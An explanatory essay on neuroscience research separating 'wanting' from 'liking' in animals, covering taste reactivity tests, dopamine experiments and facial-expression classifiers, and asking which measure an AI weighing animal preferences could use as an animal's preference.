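# Wanting and liking in animals, and which of them an AI should take as an animal's preference

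## What are wanting and liking, and why would an AI need to tell them apart?

A hungry dog hears kibble rattle into its bowl, runs to the kitchen, eats, and licks its lips. It went after the food and, as far as anyone can tell, enjoyed it. But an animal may also chase something that gives it little or no pleasure, or ignore something it would have enjoyed.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews the evidence that wanting and liking depend on separable processes in the brain. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has defended this view with his colleague Terry Robinson for more than thirty years. Until the late 1980s he thought wanting and liking were inseparable, but he changed his mind after experiments with rats in his own laboratory.

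The split between wanting and liking is a problem for anyone designing an AI to give weight to animals' preferences. The AI needs evidence of what each animal prefers, and both what the animal pursues and what gives it pleasure seem like good evidence. When the two conflict, the AI will have to favour one.

### The parts of reward

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, divide reward into hedonic impact, incentive salience and learning.

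Hedonic impact, or "liking", is the brain's immediate positive reaction to receiving a reward. The Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, a page for general readers, compares it to a gloss that particular brain systems add to the bare sensation of sweetness. Researchers detect "liking" mostly through taste reactivity, the mouth and face movements that a taste evokes. Sugar makes rats, apes and human infants stick out their tongues or lick their lips, and bitter quinine makes them gape. In *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, Berridge and Aldridge (2008) use the term hedonic hotspots for a few small brain sites that can increase "liking" reactions. Each takes up about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and a droplet of an opioid drug placed there doubles or triples the number of "liking" reactions to a sweet taste.

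Incentive salience, or "wanting", is the process that makes a reward attractive and attention-grabbing, so the animal goes after it. It can attach to the reward itself or to something the animal has learned to connect with the reward. Berridge and Aldridge insist that it is not a form of pleasure, even a faint or anticipatory one.

Learning covers the associations and expectations an animal has picked up, such as that the rattle means food or that the bowl is in the kitchen. It differs from "wanting" because an animal can know what a signal means without being motivated by it. A dog that is full presumably still knows that the rattle means food. Some drugs similarly weaken a signal's power to motivate an animal without affecting the animal's knowledge of what the signal means.

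### Why the words carry quotation marks

In ordinary speech, wanting something means aiming at it because one expects it to be good. This cognitive desire has an explicit object, draws on memory and on beliefs about what one's actions will bring about, and probably depends more on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Incentive salience needs no conscious goal and depends more on structures beneath the cortex. It usually adds urgency to a cognitive desire, but in addiction the two can conflict. A person may sincerely want to quit and still "want" the drug intensely when they encounter a reminder of it.

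"Liking" also has a conscious counterpart, the pleasure people report when asked how much they enjoyed a piece of chocolate. Berridge writes "liking" with quotation marks when he means the underlying reaction, which may or may not come with a feeling, and without them when he means the feeling itself.

The best evidence that these processes can run without awareness comes from people, because they can say what they noticed. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too weak to produce any feeling of pleasure or arousal, or any measurable effect on the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often, and many insisted that they had sampled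 the two equally. Robinson and Berridge count this as "wanting" without conscious desire. It is their interpretation that the presses reflect incentive salience and not some plainer kind of reinforcement, but the mismatch between what the users did and what they reported is hard to dispute.

The evidence for pleasure is less direct. Berridge cites experiments that flashed happy or angry faces at thirsty volunteers, too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers' ratings of their own mood did not change, but after happy faces they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it than after neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. So a positive reaction can steer behaviour without the person feeling it. The experiments don't show whether the "liking" of a sweet taste can go entirely unfelt.

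Nobody can make this comparison in animals, because an animal gives no report to compare with its behaviour. Some prominent researchers conclude that scientists should therefore not attribute emotions to animals. Joseph LeDoux, who spent years mapping what he then called the fear system of the rat, now treats verbal report as the gold standard and assumes that animals' defensive reactions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that a growling dog is almost certainly not angry, since it lacks the human concepts from which, on her theory, people construct anger. Berridge objects to the double standard. Nobody can be certain about the feelings of other human adults either, and he sees no scientific reason to demand proof for rats but not for people. That seems a fair reply to a flat denial, but it does not show that a rat licking its lips feels pleasure, and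 the quotation marks around "liking" leave that question open.

### Dopamine and cues

"Wanting" depends on the mesolimbic dopamine system. Neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain, and release dopamine there. The accumbens sends fibres to a neighbouring region, the ventral pallidum, which connects to both the cortex and deeper structures.

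Dopamine is popularly known as the pleasure chemical, and in the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, thought it caused pleasure. Robinson and Berridge report that the field has gradually accepted their view that dopamine drives "wanting" but does not cause "liking". They are judging the reception of their own theory, though, and they concede that well-known addiction researchers still write as though a shortage of dopamine reduced pleasure.

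The system responds above all to cues. A cue is a sight, sound, smell or object that the animal has learned to associate with a reward or a harm. A mild example is a clock showing that it is lunchtime, which may make a person suddenly hungry. A cue can increase "wanting" for the reward associated with it, and can itself become so attractive that animals try to eat a cue for food or drink a cue for water. Berridge and Aldridge see something similar in crack users who scrabble for white crumbs on the kitchen floor, even when they know the crumbs are sugar.

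How strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the state of its body at that moment. On this account, hunger motivates an animal mostly by making food and food cues more attractive, and much less by making it uncomfortable. Returning a rat to a place where it has often been hungry does not usually make it eat more, but a cue it learned to link with eating while hungry can make it eat even when it is no longer hungry.

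In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes an experiment that shows how quickly the state of the body can change a cue's effect. Rats learned that whenever a metal lever slid out of the wall, they would get a mouthful of water three times as salty as the ocean. They gaped at the taste and shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, a condition the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it. Every memory they had of the salt was bad, but their "wanting" had changed before they could taste it again and learn that it would now be good.

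Other changes, such as sensitization, last much longer. Sensitization is an increase in the dopamine system's response, for example after repeated drug exposure, and it can persist for months or years after the last dose. Robinson and Berridge hold that it amplifies "wanting" for the drug, mainly when a cue is present, without making the drug more pleasant.

### Four senses of utility

Economists use the word "utility" for the value of an outcome to the person who gets it, and the word hides an ambiguity. Wakker, Kahneman and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate the weight that an outcome has in a decision from its hedonic quality, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility. Berridge and Aldridge take over a fourfold version of the scheme from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. A woman ordering dinner can illustrate all of it:

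- Decision utility is the value that shows in what she chooses. She orders the oysters and passes over the soup.
- Experienced utility is how the reward feels when she gets it. Tonight the oysters are rather dull.
- Predicted utility is how much she expects to like a reward. She expected these oysters to be superb.
- Remembered utility is how good she recalls an earlier reward as having been. She remembers last summer's oysters as the best she ever ate, and has forgotten that she was on holiday and in love.

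She has made an ordinary mistake by acting on a false prediction, which came from a flattering memory. Berridge and Aldridge would call her order wrong but rational, because they define a rational decision as one in which decision utility equals predicted utility, and she chose what she expected to like best. This narrow definition doesn't require preferences to stay the same from day to day or the choice to turn out well.

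They are more interested in cases where decision utility exceeds predicted utility, meaning that someone pursues a thing more strongly than their own expectation of liking it would justify. The crack user on the kitchen floor is an example. He already knows the sugar won't get him high, so correcting his beliefs would not help.

"Wanting" and "liking" fit into this scheme, but neither matches a kind of utility exactly. "Wanting" is one component of decision utility. Another is cognitive desire, which rises and falls with predicted utility. "Liking" is close to experienced utility, though experienced utility normally means something felt. Remembered and predicted utility belong mostly to learning.

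Recording only which lever a rat presses, or how many times, therefore measures decision utility without showing how much of the pressing came from expecting something good and how much from a cue acting on an excitable dopamine system. The same limit applies to a revealed preference, which is a preference inferred only from what an individual chooses or works for.

### What an AI would need to know

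A value target is whatever an AI's designers build it to serve or promote. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, sets out the factors and priorities that the company wants its AI model Claude to weigh. Suppose a value target includes the preferences of animals. To act on it for a particular pig, the system also needs a preference input, which is the evidence about an individual that the value target counts as that individual's preference. The input might be how hard the pig will push a panel to reach straw, or how it reacts once it has the straw. Two systems with the same value target but different preference inputs could treat the same pig differently, even though both were working as their designers intended.

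People, too, choose things that they do not enjoy or later regret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, offers a well-known answer to this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to everyone. Under CEV, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, and it should act where the resulting wishes agree. The essay describes this goal but gives no method for reaching it.

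The clause about being the people we wish we were is the important one for wanting and liking. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates a man named Steve and wants to kill him, but Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because Fred would repudiate it. Extrapolating Fred's volition requires checking whether he wants each desire "included in his volition". An addict's craving would presumably fail the same test if the addict sincerely wished to be rid of it. CEV can therefore set aside a want because the person rejects it, without an outsider having to judge it bad.

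Nobody can put that question to a rat, but part of the procedure might still apply. We can at least imagine asking what a rat would do if it knew that the lever no longer delivered sugar. But the step that deals with unwelcome desires requires a creature with views about its own desires, and a way to find out what those views are. Yudkowsky notes a related problem with infants, whose volitions, extrapolated individually, might be too simple to include even a wish for what adults would call rescue. His proposal starts with living humans and lets them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees later, though other writers have since proposed counting animals from the start.

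If a person pursues something she does not enjoy, designers can ask whether she stands by the pursuit or the dislike, and her answer would settle which to count as her preference. With an animal, they can only observe what it pursues and how it reacts. For example, experimenters have produced rats that keep returning to a rod that shocks them. An AI that treated pursuit as the preference would leave the rod in the cage, while one that went by the rats' reaction to the shock would remove it. Even with more precise measurements of both, the designers would still have to choose between them.

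## How can liking be measured in an animal?

Rats can't rate their food as people can, so researchers have to infer a rat's pleasure from its behavior. Berridge (2003) describes three approaches to measuring pleasure: collecting ratings from people, measuring how hard an animal or a person will work for a reward, and recording immediate reactions to a pleasant or unpleasant event. Working for a reward depends on "wanting" as well as "liking". Recording immediate reactions comes closer to measuring "liking" alone, and the main method is the taste reactivity test.

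### Scoring a rat's face

In the early 1970s Jacob Steiner described the faces that newborn babies make at sweet and bitter tastes. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted his method for rats, using a tube to put sweet or bitter solutions directly into the rat's mouth. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015) explain in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* that the amount a rat drinks from a bowl depends partly on whether it is motivated to walk there. With the tube, the rat tastes the solution whether or not it would have gone to get it.

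Experimenters implant the tube under anaesthesia and give the rat about a week to recover. They then place it in a chamber with a transparent floor, where a camera films its mouth from below using an angled mirror while a pump delivers the solution. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, delivered one millilitre of weak sugar water over a minute.

Afterwards an observer who does not know which treatment the rat received goes through the video frame by frame. *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens* sorts the movements like this:

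- Positive: rhythmic tongue protrusions, tongue protrusions to the side, and licking of the paws.
- Negative: gapes, head shakes, face washing, flailing of the forelimbs and rubbing of the chin.
- Neutral: letting the solution drip out, ordinary grooming, and rhythmic mouth movements.

Some of these movements occur much more often than others, so scorers count them in time bins that give frequent and rare movements equal weight. They keep separate totals for positive and negative reactions, since a mixture of sugar and quinine can produce both in one session. The method is slow, and the tubes eventually fail. A nicotine experiment from September 2026, *The ratio of propylene glycol to glycerol modulates nicotine taste and reward*, limited each rat to eight sessions for that reason.

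Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day after birth, as Berridge and Kringelbach note in *Pleasure systems in the brain* (2015). Rats, mice, monkeys and apes have their own versions of these reactions. Castro and colleagues add horses and consider many of the movements homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor. That is a good reason to interpret a rat's tongue protrusions and a baby's lip-licking in the same way. But neither a newborn nor a rat can report its feelings, so the comparison doesn't confirm that either feels pleasure.

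### The same taste with a different value

Two kinds of evidence suggest that the test tracks how good or bad a taste is for the animal at that moment, as well as its sweetness. If it detected only sweetness, it would be of little use for measuring liking.

Different tastes can evoke the same reactions. Rats make similar positive movements to sugar and to weak salt water, both of which they prefer to plain water. They gape at quinine and at very strong salt water, and avoid drinking either.

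The same taste can also produce different reactions in the same animal. Hunger increases the positive reactions to sugar, and a full stomach reduces them. Rats normally gape at a 3 per cent salt solution, but when their bodies are short of sodium they lick at it as they would at sugar. Learning can also reverse a reaction. If experimenters follow a sweet taste with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, the rat later gapes at that taste instead of licking. *A Subregion of Insular Cortex Is Required for Rapid Taste-Visceral Integration* (2022) tracked such a change within one 45-minute session. Rats injected with lithium chloride received sugar at intervals, and their reactions turned from positive to negative as the drug took effect.

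It is hard to see why an animal would gape if hunger or nausea only changed how sweet the sugar tastes. Duller sweetness should make it lick less.

The reactions aren't just preparation for swallowing either. Castro and colleagues describe salt-deprived rats with damage to the central amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion and motivation. These rats no longer sought out salty water, and didn't swallow more of it when it was in their mouths. Yet their reactions to the salt still changed from disgust to "liking". Suppressing dopamine can also stop rats from eating while leaving their "liking" reactions intact.

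### Where stimulation increases "liking"

Experimenters can check more directly by changing activity in the brain's hedonic hotspots and seeing whether "liking" reactions change too. In rats, the hotspot in the nucleus accumbens lies near the front and takes up about a tenth of the structure's nearly ten cubic millimetres. Berridge and Kringelbach report that stimulating any one of the three main types of opioid receptor on neurons there increases "liking" reactions to sugar.

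Anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the brain makes, has a similar effect. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) showed that anandamide loses this effect when the same droplet also contains naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Naloxone alone did not change the rats' reactions, so ordinary "liking" does not seem to require opioid signals at that spot.

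A drug's effect depends on where it acts as well as on its chemistry. Towards the back of the same part of the accumbens is a coldspot, where the opioid drugs reduce "liking" reactions by about half. Yet one of them, which acts on mu receptors, makes rats as eager to eat when it is given in the coldspot as when it is given in the hotspot. Dopamine stimulation in the hotspot also makes rats eat more, without increasing "liking". A rat that has started eating more may therefore like its food more, less or just as much as before.

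The ventral pallidum has a hotspot of about 0.8 cubic millimetres in its rear half, where mu-opioid drugs or orexin, a brain chemical involved in hunger and arousal, more than double "liking" reactions to sugar. Opioid stimulation nearer the front reduces these reactions. The rear half also seems necessary for normal "liking", since rats with damage there gape at sugar. It is the only known site where damage has this effect. This hotspot and the one in the nucleus accumbens work together, and blocking opioid signals in either prevents opioid stimulation of the other from increasing "liking".

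Murata and Berridge reported the newest hotspot in March 2026, in the olfactory tubercle, an area next to the accumbens that receives information about smells. In 13 rats, they injected three drugs into its inner front part and compared each with a drug-free injection. An opioid drug raised "liking" reactions to 173 per cent of the comparison level, orexin to 183 per cent, and muscimol, which inhibits neurons, to 198 per cent. In 12 rats injected further to the side, the opioid lowered the reactions to 61 per cent, but the overall comparison between treatments at that site was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a coldspot is weaker.

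None of the drugs made the rats lick before the sugar arrived. If the drugs had simply triggered tongue movements, the rats should have licked with nothing in their mouths.

Berridge is an author of nearly all these mapping studies, so replications by unconnected laboratories would strengthen the evidence. A test that doesn't involve faces already provides some support. Rats came to prefer a place where they had received opioid injections into the accumbens hotspot, but not a place where they had received them elsewhere in the accumbens.

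### Could the reactions be reflexes?

The circuits for licking and gaping are in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. Grill and Norgren showed this with decerebrate rats, whose midbrains they had cut through to disconnect everything above. The rats still made the usual movements in response to sweet and bitter tastes. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* (2012) notes that infants born without most of the brain do too.

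But hunger no longer affected the decerebrate rats' reactions, and they could not learn to find a taste disgusting. Castro and colleagues conclude that in an intact animal the forebrain controls the movements the brainstem produces and adjusts them to the value of the taste. The hotspot experiments support this conclusion, because a droplet of drug in the forebrain can double the reactions to the same sugar.

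A rat needs more than its brainstem to lick at sugar when healthy and gape at it after an illness. The objection therefore doesn't apply to changes in the score, but it still applies to a single lick, which a decerebrate rat can also produce.

*Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* draws a different lesson from the decerebrate rats, taking their reactions as a sign that the forebrain is not the only area involved in "liking". Berridge and Kringelbach are open to this, and count a site in the brainstem among the hotspots. On their view, a reaction produced by the brainstem may still have something to do with pleasure.

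### Could "liking" go unfelt?

Anselme and M. Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, argue that "wanting" and "liking" are both unconscious. They treat conscious pleasure as a separate process that usually accompanies "liking", and think this helps explain why people find it so hard to change their emotions at will.

Anselme and Robinson's case for "liking" is weaker than their case for "wanting". They rely on the two human experiments described earlier, but they attribute the cocaine users' button presses to "wanting", which leaves only the experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw briefly flashed faces. How much the volunteers poured and drank could also reflect "wanting", and the volunteers' ratings of the drink reportedly changed too, so the effect was not entirely hidden from them. The paper also defines "liking" at one point as the pleasure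 felt while consuming a reward, which is hard to reconcile with its thesis.

Anselme and Robinson know of no evidence that conscious pleasure can occur without the underlying "liking". If it can't, a rat that shows no "liking" for its food is not enjoying it, while a rat that does show it may or may not be. The test would then be better at ruling out pleasure than at establishing it.

Berridge and Kringelbach think "liking" and conscious pleasure normally occur together. They also doubt that people's reports are always the better measure, since two people can rate the same experience differently if one has a wider range of past experience to compare it with.

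Some evidence comes from people with severe brain damage. A six-year-old boy born with almost no brain tissue above the thalamus smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him. His behaviour can't show what he felt, for the same reason that a rat's can't. Another patient had lost much of the frontal cortex that brain scans link to pleasure, but he could still talk, and he described "a strong feeling of happiness" at playing games with researchers. His words suggest that felt pleasure can survive the loss of those cortical areas. A rat's small frontal cortex is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to think that rats feel nothing.

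### Pleasures other than taste

Researchers can gauge how much an animal likes a taste by scoring its movements, but they have no equally well-tested list of movements for warmth, company or safety, such as a piglet might get from lying against its litter-mates under a heat lamp.

One reply is that different pleasures use many of the same brain mechanisms. Human brain scans show that food, sex, drugs, music and the company of loved ones activate overlapping areas, and Berridge and Kringelbach infer that findings about taste may apply to other pleasures. They concede that scans can't show which of the active areas cause the pleasure, and may miss small differences. According to *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* (2017), the evidence also points towards a shared basis, though much of it is still to come.

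Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave human volunteers the opioid blocker naloxone and found that it reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of reward such as money. The drug also reduced brain activity when the reward appeared, but not while the volunteers were waiting for it. Opioids therefore seem to contribute to at least one pleasure other than taste.

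An observer still can't work out what to look for in the piglet from shared machinery alone. Le Moëne and Larsson (2023), in *A New Tool for Quantifying Mouse Facial Expressions*, made a start by tracking seven facial features in freely moving mice. The mice opened their eyes wider when they tasted something palatable, but also when they received a harmless touch, which isn't necessarily pleasant. They narrowed their eyes at bitter tastes and pain.

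### Can a computer read an animal's face?

Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to train neural networks to do it. In *Cracking the Valence Code*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025) filmed mice whose heads were held still while they ran on a floating ball. They gave the mice sugar, weak salt water, a bitter solution or an electric shock to the tail. After training on 29,100 images from 10 mice, a network identified the stimulus in new trials from nine mice with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 21 per cent for shuffled data. A second network, trained on 13 mice, could separate pleasant from unpleasant expressions in mice it had not been trained on.

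The 93 per cent measures how well the network recognised what had happened to the mouse, not how much the mouse liked it. The tests that used drugs instead of tastes are more informative. After an injection of alcohol, the faces of seven mice came to resemble the typical response to sugar and salt, while the faces of another seven given lithium chloride came to resemble the response to bitterness and shock.

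Even so, it is unclear whether these facial expressions reflect "liking" alone. Chen and colleagues linked them to activity in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain where many dopamine neurons originate. If dopamine drives "wanting", as Berridge argues, a system that analyzes the whole face may pick up some "wanting" too.

The same difficulty arises with horses. *Identifying Novel Emotions and Wellbeing of Horses from Videos Through Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites an earlier network that distinguished four states with 76 per cent accuracy. One of them was positive anticipation, in which an animal expects a reward it doesn't have yet. This is closer to "wanting" than to "liking".

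Phelipon, Lansade and Razzaq (2025), in *Using deep learning models to decode emotional states in horses*, trained networks on images of ridden horses that people had labelled by hand. Their best network using the head alone reached 87 per cent accuracy, with 79 per cent precision and 97 per cent recall, so it missed few of the labelled cases but raised a fair number of false alarms. Accuracy here means agreement with the human labels, so if the labellers consistently made a mistake, a network that repeated it would be scored as correct.

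Most work on animal faces outside the laboratory has concerned pain, stress or fear. For example, in *Automated analysis of emotional expressions in dogs based on geometric morphometrics*, Martvel and Riemer (2025) analysed owners' videos of pet dogs during New Year's Eve fireworks. Detecting fear would help an AI protect a dog from fireworks, but it would not show which of two comfortable beds the dog enjoys more. A system trained on one species also may not work on another, because facial anatomy and the meaning of expressions differ between species (*Artificial Intelligence-Based Decoding of Animal Micro-Expressions*, 2026).

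The approach fails for insects because, as Anselme and Robinson note, their rigid head capsules make no expressions to score. Insects do have dopamine, as do worms, molluscs and crustaceans, and researchers can study pursuit even in very simple animals. Flatworms, for example, come to prefer a place where they have received methamphetamine, which acts on the dopamine system. An AI that relied on facial "liking" would have no evidence of an insect's preferences, even if it could see exactly what the insect was trying to reach.

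## What shows that wanting and liking are separate processes?

To find out whether wanting and liking are separate processes, researchers have to interfere with an animal's brain or body and see whether its pursuit of a food changes while its "liking" reactions stay the same. Watching ordinary meals isn't enough, because animals usually pursue what they like. Most of these experiments altered dopamine, either by destroying the neurons that release it or by raising its level. One experiment used salt hunger instead, and showed that a cue can attract an animal that has no good memories of what the cue predicts.

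### Rats that starve beside their food

Rats that lose most of their forebrain dopamine stop eating and drinking. They can still walk, chew and swallow, but unless someone feeds them they starve, even when food is within reach. Roy Wise, an addiction researcher, once believed that blocking dopamine takes the pleasure out of food and every other reward. He later retracted the idea, but it would explain why these rats don't eat.

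In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) tested that explanation by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. They injected it where the fibres leading to the nucleus accumbens run close to those leading to the neostriatum, a larger neighbouring structure. Ten other rats had the same operation without the toxin. The experimenters used a stomach tube to feed the rats that stopped eating, and analysed only the 12 that ate nothing by themselves throughout the tests. These rats showed no sign of "wanting" food.

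When sugar water ran into their mouths, the rats without dopamine licked as much as the control rats did, and they licked more at a stronger solution. They also gaped at quinine. A rat with only a brainstem reacts in the same ways, so Berridge and Robinson added a test that such a rat fails. They gave the rats a new sweet mixture three times, making them ill with lithium chloride after each one. Afterwards the rats without dopamine gaped at the mixture just as the controls did. In a third test, the sedative diazepam, which makes normal rats react more positively to sweet tastes, had the same effect on the rats without dopamine. The last two tests showed that these rats' forebrains could still decrease and increase "liking".

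Robinson and Berridge wrote in their 2024 review that these rats had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in both the neostriatum and the accumbens, but only a few had lost that much. On average, the 12 rats had lost 90 per cent in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98 per cent in the neostriatum, and three had lost more than 99 per cent in both structures. Those three licked at sugar as the controls did. All three learned to gape at the mixture that preceded nausea, although one also went on licking at it. Three rats are too few to rule out a modest loss of pleasure, but a modest loss would not make an animal starve.

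Other laboratories have found a similar pattern with different methods. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that mice that cannot make dopamine still preferred sugar water to plain water. In *Locomotor- and Reward-Enhancing Effects of Cocaine Are Differentially Regulated by Chemogenetic Stimulation*, researchers temporarily suppressed the activity of dopamine neurons in mice. With eight mice in each group, the treated mice did less work at a touchscreen for sweetened milk, but when the milk was free they drank as much as the others and preferred it to water just as strongly. Neither experiment measured taste reactions, and drinking free milk also takes some "wanting". The results support the claim that losing dopamine doesn't make sweet tastes unattractive, but they are weaker evidence of how much pleasure remains.

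### Raising dopamine

If dopamine caused pleasure, more of it should make sugar more enjoyable. Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, tested mice with a mutation that left them only 10 per cent of the normal amount of dopamine transporter, the protein that clears dopamine after neurons release it, and raised the dopamine between their neurons by 70 per cent. These mice wanted sweet rewards more than normal mice did, but didn't like them more.

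The mice ate and drank more than normal mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less often, resisted distractions better and took a more direct route. But when they tasted sugar, they made no more "liking" reactions than normal mice.

There are two reasons for caution about the runway results. First, according to *Dopamine Transporter Deficient Rodents*, hyperactivity is the most pronounced trait of animals like these, though in mice with a partial deficiency it appears only in new surroundings. Hyperactivity would explain why a mouse left the start box early, but less obviously why it ran straight to the goal and ignored distractions. Second, in *Towards trans-diagnostic mechanisms in psychiatry*, rats with a faulty version of the same transporter failed to approach a cue for food, and sugar water made up only 54 per cent of what they drank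 when they could choose between it and plain water. So a transporter defect does not reliably increase "wanting". One guess is that a constant excess of dopamine can mask the brief bursts that a cue normally sets off.

Amphetamine, which makes neurons release more dopamine, allows a cleaner test because experimenters can put it into one part of a normal brain for a short time. Wyvell and Berridge put it into the nucleus accumbens of rats in 2000, in an experiment that Berridge and colleagues summarise. The rats had learned to work for sugar and to associate a particular cue with it. During the test they got no sugar. They worked harder whenever the cue came on for 30 seconds, and amphetamine made this increase much larger. It did not make them work harder when the cue was absent.

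This pattern rules out simpler explanations. If amphetamine had only made the rats restless, they would have worked harder all the time. They can't have been responding to a better taste, because there was no sugar to taste. When the experimenters put sugar in the rats' mouths in a separate test, amphetamine did not increase their "liking" reactions.

Berridge and Robinson describe rats that ate avidly whenever an electric current ran through an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger. During the stimulation, the rats showed no more "liking" for sweet tastes than before, and if anything showed more disgust.

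Nearly all of this evidence comes from changing "wanting" without changing "liking". Changing "liking" alone has proved harder, because an opioid droplet in a hedonic hotspot makes a rat eat more as well as lick more. But experimenters can remove the extra "liking" by blocking opioid signals in the pallidum hotspot, and Berridge and colleagues report that a droplet in the accumbens hotspot then still makes rats eat more. This result and the opposite effects of the same drug in the coldspot would be very odd if eating and "liking" reactions were two measures of the same process.

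### The salt lever

Even if "wanting" differs from present "liking", it might still depend on past "liking". An animal could pursue whatever it remembers enjoying, or whatever those memories lead it to expect it will enjoy. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge (2013) tried to rule this out with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which rats rushed to a lever that had always meant a horribly salty mouthful.

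The experimenters trained 12 rats, delivering solutions through tubes in their mouths. When one lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, the rat received a 9 per cent salt solution. When a lever on the opposite wall slid out with a different sound, it received a sugar solution, and when a third lever slid out, it received nothing. The rats did not have to do anything to get either solution. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

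After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe sodium shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared, but no solution followed. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever had come out. The rats' behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that had not been paired with a solution.

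The rats tasted the salt again only after this. They made 40 times as many positive reactions to it as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many disgust reactions. Yet these pleasant tastes did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. Five days later, after the rats had eaten enough salt to restore their sodium, the lever lost much of its attraction. They had not tasted the strong solution since the day they enjoyed it, so their most recent memories of it were good, but many still drew back from the lever.

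In the terms that Berridge and Aldridge borrow from Kahneman, the lever's decision utility had risen while its remembered utility was still negative. Memory of pleasure can't explain the rats' approach because they had no such memory. Ordinary prediction can't explain it either, because a rat that judges how good something will be by how good it has been should have expected another disgusting mouthful.

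Robinson and Berridge argue against another explanation, that rats are born expecting salt to taste good when the body lacks it and so can predict a pleasure they have never had. They cite older experiments in which rats had learned that a particular action produced salt. When these rats became short of sodium for the first time, they did not perform the action more until they had tasted salt in that state. If they had expected to enjoy the salt, they would have had reason to act sooner. In some other experiments, sodium-short rats did press a lever associated with salt more often, but that lever was a distinctive cue as well as a means of getting salt, so it could attract them directly.

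Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever reminded the rats of the salty taste itself, and that their brains gave that taste a new value to suit the body's current need. The argument relies on comparing experiments with different procedures, so an inborn expectation remains possible. Such an expectation would be odd, though, because it would have to work for cues but not for actions.

The salt experiment separates "wanting" from what an animal has learned about past rewards, but it does not show "wanting" without "liking", because "liking" changed too. More than 80 per cent of the rats made positive mouth movements towards the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted salt again, and the salt itself turned out to taste good to them. The dopamine experiments are needed to separate "wanting" from present "liking".

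### A formula for "wanting"

The idea that a cue's attraction depends on the body's state is older than this experiment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s, Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of its reward's motivating power. In the 1980s, Toates added that this power varies with hunger, thirst and other needs, as the pleasantness of food does.

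Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the idea into a formula:

value of the cue now = adjusted reward + γ × value of what comes next

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The adjustment starts from r, the learned value of the reward that goes with the cue, and changes it by a factor κ (kappa) that stands for the animal's present state. Zhang and colleagues allow two ways of doing this:

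- Multiplicative: adjusted reward = κ × r
- Additive: adjusted reward = r + log κ

If the body is in the same state as during training, κ equals 1 and both versions return the learned value unchanged. An appetite raises κ above 1, and being full lowers it towards zero. The learned value in memory stays the same, so the animal doesn't have to learn anything new when its state changes.

Suppose that training has given the salt a value of −2 and that nothing of interest follows it, so the second term is zero. These numbers and the values of κ below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

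| State of the body | κ | Multiplicative: κ × (−2) | Additive: −2 + log κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Slightly short of sodium | 3 | −6 | −0.9 |
| Very short of sodium | 20 | −40 | +1.0 |

Multiplying the lever's negative value by a larger positive κ makes it more negative, so by that rule the rats should have fled further from the lever the more they needed salt. If log κ is added instead, a large enough κ raises the value above zero and makes the lever attractive.

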